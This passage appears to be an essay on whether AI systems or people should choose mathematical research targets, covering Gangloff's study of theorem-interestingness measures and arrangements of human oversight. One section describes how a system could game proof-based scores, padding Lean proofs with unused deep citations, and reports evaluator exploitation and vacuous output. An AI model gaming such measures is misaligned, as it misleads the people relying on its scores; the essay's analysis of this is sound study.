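The concept was homology, which grew out of a puzzle about polyhedra. Leonhard Euler conjectured that $V - E + F$ is always 2 for a solid with $V$ vertices, $E$ edges and $F$ faces. A cube gives $8 - 12 + 6 = 2$, but a square picture frame with 16 faces gives $16 - 32 + 16 = 0$. The frame has a hole, and mathematicians eventually accounted for holes with three numbers, $b_0$, $b_1$ and $b_2$. The first, $b_0$, counts the separate pieces of a surface. For surfaces like these, $b_1$ is twice the number of holes and $b_2$ is 1. The alternating sum $b_0 - b_1 +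 b_2$ always equals $V - E + F$, giving $1 - 0 + 1 = 2$ for the cube and $1 - 2 + 1 = 0$ for the frame.

The data consisted of matrices describing surfaces made of triangles. A "conjecturing agent" combined the matrices' dimensions, ranks and nullities into statements. It got its largest reward when an automatic prover could prove a statement, and a small one for making statements longer. An opposing "skeptical agent" lost whenever a proof succeeded, and could bring in counterexamples by changing how much weight each surface had. The rewards made no reference to holes or Euler's formula.

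On data from spheres and doughnut-shaped surfaces, only the full system produced a statement linking $b_1$ to $V - E + F$; none of the reduced versions did. Of the full system's 410 statements, 2.5% contained $V - E + F$ and 5.7% contained $b_1$. None of the 750 statements made by the conjecturing part alone, without learning or an opponent, contained either. Removing the reward for provability but keeping both agents lowered the share with $b_1$ to 3.2% and hardly changed the share with $V - E + F$. Feedback from proofs therefore seems to help mainly with $b_1$, the less obvious concept.

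People had still made some of the most important choices. They picked surfaces as the subject and supplied the ranks and nullities, from which a single subtraction gives each $b_i$. They also added checks against degenerate statements, such as formulas that are true of every surface in the data. More than nine-tenths of the statements contained neither concept, and the system did not single out the ones that did. Aggarwal and colleagues could recognize the valuable statements because they knew what they were looking for, but in a new subject someone would have to rank all 410 statements.

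### What mathematicians single out

Many recent systems leave this ranking to a language model. Evidence is mixed on how well these models' judgements agree with people's. Gangloff cites work by Mishra and colleagues, who found that language models don't reliably match human judgements of how interesting a mathematical problem is. Gu and Krenn found that GPT-4o predicted which research ideas experts would like about as well as a model trained on the experts' ratings, though neither did especially well.

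Gangloff's own study, published in November 2026, tests a language-model judge and many of the other measures against choices that mathematicians had already made. It uses 237,115 theorems from Mathlib and three ways in which people single some of them out:

- Contributors mark 3,205 theorems as main results in the documentation of their files.
- Curators link theorems from four lists, which include a list of 100 famous theorems and an undergraduate curriculum.
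- The community gives 1,684 theorems a name, such as Fermat's little theorem.

These groups overlap very little. Gangloff described each theorem by 15 features that anyone can calculate once the theorem is proved. Some describe the statement, such as its length, its number of hypotheses and how predictable its text is to a language model. Others describe the proof, such as its length relative to the statement, the length of the chain of earlier results it depends on, and how evenly it draws on different subfields. Gangloff then used a standard statistical method to weight the features, and tested the weights on files that weren't used to set them.

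The measure of success is the AUROC, which is the probability that a theorem people singled out ranks above one they didn't. Suppose people chose two theorems out of five. There are six pairs of a chosen and an unchosen theorem, and if the ranking gets five of them right, the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.833. Random ranking gives 0.5 on average. Gangloff compared only theorems from the same subfield:

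| Ranking by | Marked as main result | On a list | Named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later use in other proofs | 0.581 | 0.630 | 0.634 |
| Proof length relative to statement | 0.685 | 0.666 | 0.693 |
| Height of the chain of earlier results | 0.725 | 0.715 | 0.708 |
| All 15 features | 0.783 | 0.833 | 0.830 |
| Language-model judge, statement only | 0.759 | 0.814 | 0.767 |
| Features and judge combined | 0.813 | 0.871 | 0.844 |

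No single feature did as well as all 15 together, which counts against systems that select by one criterion, such as the ratio of proof to statement. Adding data on later use changed the AUROC by at most 0.003, so counting uses, the substitute that Bengio and Whitammer suggested, adds almost nothing to the features available when a theorem is new.

The judge was Qwen2.5-32B, a language model from 2024, which rated each theorem from 0 to 9 without seeing its name. When Gangloff also gave it the proofs for a subset of about 24,000 theorems, it matched the features on marked and named theorems and beat them by 0.045 on the lists. Gangloff attributes this lead to information the model has about which results people teach and survey, which isn't in the theorem itself. Newer models may do better.

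The three groups of people also valued much the same things. A single set of shared weights scored 0.758 for marked theorems, which is 0.258 above chance. Weights fitted specially to marked theorems scored 0.283 above chance, so the shared weights kept 91% of that margin. They kept 99% for listed theorems and 98% for named ones. The shared weights favour theorems whose proofs are long relative to the statement, rest on a deep chain of results and draw on several subfields. Giving each subfield its own weights did not improve the predictions, though Gowers's contrast between problem-solvers and theory-builders might suggest that it would. Individual authors had stable tastes of their own, but these were small compared with what they shared.

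An AUROC of 0.783 is less useful when most candidates are dull. Only about one theorem in 74 is marked as a main result. At this AUROC, a typical cut-off might let through 60% of the marked theorems and 20% of the rest, or about 1,900 marked theorems and 47,000 others. A machine that generates its own theorems would probably produce an even smaller share of good ones.

### Ranking questions before anyone has proved them

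Gangloff's theorems all have proofs, but a system choosing what to work on has only a statement. It can't use the length of the proof or the chain of results the proof depends on, which carry much of the information.

The size of this effect depends on the material. In Mathlib, the statement features alone score 0.674 for marked theorems and about 0.80 for listed and named ones. Gangloff also tried to predict which results from 20,144 research papers appear in the papers' introductions. On this task, the statement features scored only 0.529, barely above chance. Features of the informal proofs raised the score to 0.626, and the language-model judge, which was given only the statements, reached 0.669. A language model is therefore the best of these options for unproved research-level questions, though it is not very accurate.

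Even this comparison makes the measures look better than they are, because it includes only statements that a mathematician thought worth writing down. The papers don't contain the false, trivial or pointless conjectures that mathematicians rejected, and a machine would have to recognize those too.

Some systems choose conjectures that their prover can only just prove, a rule they can apply before they have a proof. But difficulty is a weak sign of interest here too. In a sample of 8,539 Mathlib theorems, an automatic prover solved 8.2% of those that people had singled out and 38.1% of random ones. Most of this difference comes from the size of the proofs, and the prover's success rate on its own gave an AUROC of only 0.53 to 0.56.

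Gangloff tested whether the measures can predict later choices. Trained on Mathlib's lists from four past dates, the features predicted which theorems curators would add later with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.85. Most of the additions were classical results, so this is stronger evidence about how the lists will grow than about how mathematics will develop. Predicting which results in a paper other authors would cite was harder. The features scored 0.569, the judge 0.591 and both together 0.601. A simpler predictor scored 0.625 using only the authors' own presentation, meaning whether they stated a result in the introduction and whether they called it a theorem or a lemma. Adding the machine measures to this predictor improved it slightly.

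New definitions are even harder to judge. Contributors to Mathlib also mark main definitions, and the features available at the start predicted these with an AUROC of only 0.609. Later use predicted them better, with an AUROC of 0.677, but a definition's form barely predicted how much people would later use it. If a machine had invented Kummer's ideal numbers, a measure like this could hardly have shown their value before someone had proved something with them.

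### Borrowing taste instead of problems

A measure that learns from human choices still borrows significance, but with weaker evidence that people care about the result. When FunSearch improves a bound on cap sets, people have already said that they care about that bound. A fitted measure can give a high score to a new theorem that nobody has said anything about, only because it resembles others that people chose.

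That resemblance can be informative well beyond the original library. Gangloff applied Mathlib's shared weights to Metamath, a library that a different community built on a different logic. The weights identified the theorems on Metamath's list of 100 famous results with an AUROC of 0.769, almost as good as the 0.778 of weights fitted to Metamath itself. But they ranked its named elementary laws, such as the commutative law, below ordinary results (AUROC 0.416). A measure that favors long proofs and deep chains will undervalue such laws, even though much of mathematics depends on them.

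The measure also reproduces the biases of the people whose choices it was trained on. Gangloff notes that reviewers, curators and authors may favour established results and their own areas. Before Thurston posed his conjecture, most topologists undervalued the geometry behind it, and a measure trained on their choices might have done the same. Agreement between communities doesn't rule out shared biases, since mathematicians everywhere learn from many of the same textbooks.

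The other methods also borrow from human judgment. FERMAT's evolved measures were learned from a textbook list. Bengio and Whitammer want an objective that needs no human labels, but they still suggest first training a system on theorems that people find interesting. Gangloff proposes adding a feature that records whether a result settles a known problem and how long that problem had been open, using sources such as the database of Erdős problems. This would probably improve the predictions, but it would not help with a question that a machine had just posed.

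### When a system aims at the measure

A measure of interestingness can predict human choices well and still fail once a system searches for whatever scores highest on it. AlphaEvolve found gaps even in evaluators that only had to check a precise condition, and an interestingness measure is much less precise.

A system could game several of Gangloff's features because they describe the proof, which the system itself writes. Lean will accept a proof of 1 + 1 = 2 that first cites deep theorems from five subfields and then never uses them. The citations make the proof longer, the chain beneath it higher and its range of subfields wider, and the shared weights reward all three. Removing unused steps before scoring would stop this trick, but a system could instead use the deep theorems in a pointless detour. The weights also reward written-out hypotheses, but restating a theorem about all whole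 numbers so that it covers only even numbers above 10 adds two hypotheses and makes the theorem weaker.

Gangloff did not run a system against the measure, but one experiment comes close. A language model wrote dull variants of theorems that people had singled out, such as special cases, weaker versions and routine generalizations. An automatic prover checked the variants, and the task was then to pick the original from a group of typically six candidates. The weights fitted to marked theorems ranked the original first in 28% of groups, compared with 21% by chance and 34% for the judge. The weights failed partly because they score longer statements higher. Across a library this helps to separate main results from small lemmas, but within a group the weaker and more general versions are often longer than the original.

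Training specifically on such comparisons raised the figure to 55%, but most of the gain came from features that measured how well a statement fitted the text before it in the file. People had written that text to lead up to the original theorem, so it revealed which statement was the original. Without those features, the figure dropped to 33%. Gangloff then removed the features that count a statement's arguments and trained the measure without any special cases. This version ranked special cases above the originals 84% of the time. It had learned how the language model writes each kind of variant rather than what makes a theorem worth stating. The language model wasn't writing variants to get a high score, and a system that did would probably make the measure even less reliable.

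FERMAT provides more direct evidence, because its program did follow the evolved measures. Starting from arithmetic, it found about five times as many textbook items as it did with random choice, so following an imperfect measure can be much better than having none. But Tsoukalas and colleagues found that even their best measures overrated equality, so the program filled its theory with redundant or vacuous statements. These statements didn't lower the count of textbook items, except by taking up the program's time.

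Bengio and Whitammer suggest a search method that might limit the damage from a flawed measure. A system would generate statements with probability proportional to their scores, instead of looking only for the highest score. A statement that scored 9 would appear nine times as often as one that scored 1. This keeps the output varied, so one flaw in the measure is less likely to dominate the search. But if the measure overrates a large family of empty statements, they will still make up most of the output.

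Gangloff recommends judging a new definition by its use, and choosing among variants of a theorem by what each one helps to prove. Padding a proof would then no longer be enough to score well. However, if the system also produces the later theorems, it could quickly write a thousand dull ones that use its own definition. A thousand uses in human papers are better evidence, because they mean that many people thought the definition was worth adopting.

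## Who should choose the research targets

Someone who chooses a research target sets the objective that a system then pursues. People have chosen nearly all the targets so far, but there are four basic arrangements:

- People choose each problem.
- People choose an area, and a machine chooses problems within it.
- A machine proposes problems, and people approve or reject them.
- A machine chooses alone.

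Each arrangement requires people to judge something different, and they may be much better at some of these judgements than at others.

### People choose each problem

When people choose research targets, they have to judge whether a problem matters before anyone has solved it, and whether its score or formal statement matches what they want to know. AlphaEvolve's users choose targets this way, as did Levent Alpöge, who said after graduating from Harvard in 2014 that his dream was to solve the Riemann hypothesis, according to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*.

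AI companies have mostly worked on the same assumption. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026) notes that Google's AI co-scientist, which proposes scientific hypotheses, needs a scientist to specify the research goal, and that OpenAI wanted to hire "world-class academics" to work alongside its models. The paper also describes four attempts to have language models do research on their own, but the researchers still had to intervene at key points. The Stanford Daily's *Stanford symposium brings together Fields medalists and AI researchers* (2026) reports that participants at a meeting that included OpenAI and Google DeepMind staff roughly agreed that deciding which questions matter is still a human task.

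Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, argue that choosing research questions should remain a human task. Even if human participation stops making much difference to research, they write, mathematicians will still have to formulate and prioritize questions. They concede that AI may eventually do this better too, but respond that people look for mathematical truths to expand human knowledge and understanding, not just to produce more theorems. They therefore want the profession to care less about who proved what first, and more about judgement, vision and stewardship of a shared mathematical culture.

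If the aim is human understanding, people should decide what counts as success, but that doesn't mean they should pick every target. A patient can decide which side effects are worth accepting for pain relief and still leave the choice of drug to a doctor. If a machine could predict better than mathematicians which questions they would learn most from, letting it choose would serve the aim that Etingof and Gerovitch describe.

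Etingof and Gerovitch's better argument is about skill. In their summary of the essay, they compare mathematical expertise to a fire department, which a society maintains for emergencies. Expertise takes years to build, and people keep it only by using it. If mathematicians stopped choosing problems, few people might soon be able to tell whether a machine was choosing well. This is a reason to keep some human choice even if the machine's choices are better.

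They also propose a small research lab that would exercise this skill. A faculty member and students brainstorm together, and the students take notes. The faculty member then asks an AI system to respond to the notes, and the group checks the response together. The order matters because the participants have to think of their own questions and ideas before they see the AI's.

A year earlier, the number theorist Alex Kontorovich gave mathematicians a similar role in *The Shape of Math To Come* (2025). If AI-assisted mathematics becomes normal, he expects people to identify which problems to pursue, recognize when distant areas might connect, and provide ideas that guide automated searches. Machines have already taken over some of this work. The model that disproved the unit distance conjecture itself made the connection with algebraic number theory. Kontorovich also expected the Riemann hypothesis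 to remain formidable for AI systems, and Alpöge released his Lean proof 14 months later. There is much less evidence that machines can choose problems well.

People choosing research targets can pose new questions as well as pick from old lists. Auffinger looks to other sciences for new questions. He points out that fields of biology can emerge or disappear within a few years when a technology such as gene editing lets people observe or manipulate something new. He hopes AI will likewise lead mathematicians to new questions and perhaps make it easier for them to work with other sciences. He still wants mathematics pursued for its own sake to be the foundation of the field, and thinks the field's purpose will remain to ask questions and to understand.

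### Which people choose

People who agree that mathematics is for people may still disagree about whose priorities should count. Eisenstadt and Metz report in *Anthropic researcher claims AI helped solve 150-year-old Riemann hypothesis* that OpenAI and Anthropic have worked for years to demonstrate their models' abilities on hard problems in mathematics and the life sciences. A company that wants to impress people has good reason to pick a famous problem, even if solving it would teach mathematicians little. The 25 Fields medallists who called problem-solving only a proxy for understanding would probably have chosen different problems.

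Competition can affect which problems AI companies choose. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it took up the Navier–Stokes problem after hearing that rival researchers were close to a solution. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster had been working on the problem, and Buckmaster said that OpenAI reached its answer by the route they had been following. Some people accuse OpenAI of using unpublished research that mathematicians had shared with its tools, which the company strongly denies.

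The Navier–Stokes problem was significant, but a rival's progress is a poor reason to work on it. If another team is about to solve a problem by the same route, a second effort mainly produces the answer a little sooner. OpenAI reportedly spent millions of dollars on Navier–Stokes. That money might have done more for mathematics if spent on a problem that nobody was close to solving.

Hofer (2026), in *Who Will Lead Mathematical AI?*, warns that if mathematicians refuse to take part in developing mathematical AI, companies, engineers and government agencies will choose the questions, goals and standards. Mathematicians might then be invited only to check results or maintain databases. He mentions a report that Japan joined the Genesis Mission, an American government research programme, on condition that AI for mathematics be a priority. This is a single second-hand report, and Hofer says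 he is speculating about what it means, but it suggests that such priorities can be negotiated.

A convenient tool can also distort people's choices. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, argue that the McNamara fallacy, which is to concentrate on what one can measure and ignore the rest, influences which problems AI systems work on. In mathematics, the equivalent would be to prefer a question because it has an evaluator. First Things' *Mathematics After AI* claims that research agendas are already shifting towards areas that suit automation. It points to the excitement over AI solving Erdős problems, but this is weak evidence that mathematicians have changed what they work on.

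### The machine chooses within an area

When people choose only an area, they don't need to state each question in advance. They still have to judge whether the area is worth searching and, afterwards, which results matter. The program AM explored number theory this way in the 1970s, and several recent systems do something similar in the natural sciences.

*Kosmos* (2025) describes a system that starts with a dataset and an open-ended objective. For up to 12 hours, it generates hypotheses, analyses the data and searches the literature, reading an average of 1,500 papers per run. Independent scientists found 79.4% of the statements in its reports accurate. In mathematics, a proof checker could catch false theorems, but it couldn't show which hypotheses were worth exploring.

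*Accelerating Scientific Discovery with Autonomous Goal-evolving Agents* (2025) lets the system revise its own objectives. One process proposes objectives, and another searches for candidates that meet them. For instance, a search scored only on how strongly a molecule binds to its target might return one that nobody can manufacture, so the next round would also score ease of manufacture. AlphaEvolve's users make such corrections by hand when a score rewards the wrong thing. If the system makes them, people have to check that the new objective still serves the original purpose.

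Systems without a fixed score also need a way to tell whether they are making progress. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) reports on the Station, a system of many AI agents. Its developers adapted it for five open-ended research tasks that people, not the agents, had chosen, adding a supervisor and a procedure that prompts the agents to reassess their work. They report that the agents recovered known findings and made new discoveries, but also cite case studies in which similar systems showed poor research judgement and assessed novelty unreliably.

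Choosing each problem for a machine is a good way to limit what it pursues when the problems are small and scored. For example, a search for cap sets in dimension 8 can return only cap sets in dimension 8. The choice is much less limiting for a problem like the Riemann hypothesis, where almost any part of number theory might turn out to be useful. Alpöge chose one statement, and Claude worked out parts of the proof that he couldn't reliably explain. A system working on a hard problem chooses most of the smaller questions along the way, so the person who picks the problem is in effect picking an area.

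### The machine chooses alone

If a machine chose its own targets without approval, people would only have to judge whether to keep running it and which results to read. The mathematical physicist Yang-Hui He has set out a test for discoveries of this kind. He (2025), in *Mathematics*, calls it the Birch Test, after Bryan Birch, who helped formulate one of the Clay Institute's prize problems. An AI-guided discovery passes if it is:

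- automatic, meaning that nobody intervenes in the choice of data, literature or algorithm;
- interpretable, meaning that a human expert can make sense of the statement;
- non-trivial, meaning that it is significant to the scientific community.

He wrote in November 2025 that no discovery had passed the test, although three had come close. FunSearch's and AlphaEvolve's results fail because people chose the problems and wrote the evaluators. Even a discovery that passed would depend on human judgement, since an expert must understand it and other researchers must find it significant. He imagines a distant future in which AI settles every major conjecture and proposes new problems, and mathematicians become "priests to oracles" who interpret the results for everyone else.

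His account of where conjectures come from provides some of the best support for letting machines choose targets. As a teenager, Gauss noticed in tables of primes that the number of primes up to $x$ is roughly $x/\log x$. There are 168 primes up to 1,000, where the formula gives about 145, and 78,498 up to a million, where it gives about 72,382. The ratio of the actual count to the formula's value falls from 1.16 to 1.08, and Gauss's guess, which later became the prime number theorem, amounted to saying that this ratio approaches 1. According to He, the Riemann hypothesis also arose from experiments with numbers. A machine can look for patterns in far more tables than a person can, and some of those patterns may lead to questions that nobody has listed.

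In *A New Dawn For Mathematical Progress* (2026), the philosopher and mathematician Atoosa Kasirzadeh gives another reason to look beyond lists by contrasting two models of progress. In the checklist model, mathematics advances by proving items on a list of major problems that people drew up fairly recently. In the generative encounter model, mathematics is always unfinished, and how it develops depends, at least for now, on human purposes, desires and experience.

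People who follow the checklist model can lose their direction once the listed problems are solved, and this would become a general difficulty if the exhaustion argument were right. Alpöge described his own success as "a loss of a principal guiding light", according to TechRadar's *Claude helps Anthropic mathematician solve a 167-year-old math problem*. The generative encounter model avoids this difficulty because it allows for new questions, but it includes human purposes and so gives no reason to leave the choice of targets to a machine alone.

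Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) make the stronger claim, in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, that any superhuman AI must be open-ended. They define open-endedness in terms of novelty and learnability. Roughly, the system's output must keep surprising an observer, who must also get better at predicting it by studying more of it. A list of even numbers isn't open-ended because it soon stops being surprising, and neither is a series of coin tosses, because studying past tosses doesn't help anyone predict the next one.

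One argument for letting machines set their own goals is that people can only set goals they can state, and some questions need concepts that nobody has yet. A system that pursued only human goals would therefore never get beyond human concepts.

The conclusion is too strong, because an old question can lead to new concepts, as Fermat's Last Theorem led Kummer to ideal numbers. A human question can also lead a machine to new concepts, but only to those that help with the question, so a machine restricted to human questions might still miss others. Open-ended search still needs human judgement. Hughes and colleagues are interested in systems that are open-ended to a human observer, and results that nobody could learn from wouldn't qualify.

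A machine's choice of problems may also reflect past tastes. Bisht and colleagues argue that training language models on people's preferences pushes their output towards consensus. A model trained this way might choose more conventional problems than an independent-minded mathematician such as Thurston would.

Bad research targets can do harm even if people use only the good results. A useless result uses computing time, and mathematicians have to look at it before they can ignore it. If a machine produces thousands, they may never get to the good ones. The argument that people will simply ignore what is useless works better for mistakes in formal definitions. According to Kontorovich, the AI researcher Christian Szegedy thinks people will correct mistakes in useful statements by using them, and that mistakes in useless statements are harmless because nobody builds on them.

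### The machine proposes and people approve

Human approval of machine-generated questions could combine the advantages of the other arrangements. The machine can generate questions that nobody has thought of, and people can reject the ones they consider pointless. To do that, they need to understand each question and judge its importance before anyone has answered it. Mathematicians have long chosen among Graffiti's conjectures in roughly this way. In OpenAI's October release, by contrast, the company selected answers after the model had produced them.

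Approval depends on people having time to read the proposals. Kontorovich imagined a system that writes 100 papers a day, 99 of them correct. He wouldn't rely on it, because he would have to check all 100 to find the faulty one. He would prefer a system that produced ten papers a year with formal proofs. If all 100 papers had formal proofs, he could trust the theorems, but someone would still have to find the ones worth reading. Sontag writes in *Mathematics in the Age of AI* that a system may generate thousands of correct theorems, but "it takes judgment to recognize the few that matter".

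Suppose a machine proposes 10,000 problems a day, 100 of them worthwhile, and a panel of mathematicians can read 200. If the panel picks its 200 at random, it will see about two of the worthwhile problems. If it picks them using a learned interestingness measure about as accurate as the best judge of unproved statements in Gangloff's test on research papers, it will see about seven, assuming the measure's scores for worthwhile and other problems follow bell curves of equal width. People would officially approve every target, but the measure would have filtered out about 93 of the 100 worthwhile problems before anyone saw them.

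The panel could find out what it was missing by also reading 20 randomly chosen rejected problems a day. After 100 days, it would have read 2,000 and found about 19 worthwhile ones. That would be enough to estimate roughly how many worthwhile problems the measure was rejecting, and perhaps to notice what they had in common.

Reading more doesn't help when a proposal needs concepts that the panel lacks. If a machine in Euler's time had proposed that $b_0 - b_1 + b_2$ always equals $V - E + F$, and had given a recipe for calculating $b_0$, $b_1$ and $b_2$, mathematicians could have checked that the two sides agreed for a cube and a picture frame. But the three numbers would have seemed arbitrary, and nobody would have had much reason to prefer this identity to a hundred others.

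At the Stanford symposium, Tao suggested judging a proof by whether somebody can give a talk about it and take questions. A panel could apply the same test to proposed problems, approving one only when somebody can explain to colleagues why it matters. This would stop people from approving questions they don't understand. It would also be slow and reject some good questions only because they came too early.

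Bisht and colleagues recommend a central repository for registering every hypothesis an AI system generates. If it also recorded the mathematical problems that panels turned down, mathematicians could search it again whenever they developed new concepts, and recover an identity like the one about $b_0$, $b_1$ and $b_2$ once they knew what the numbers meant.
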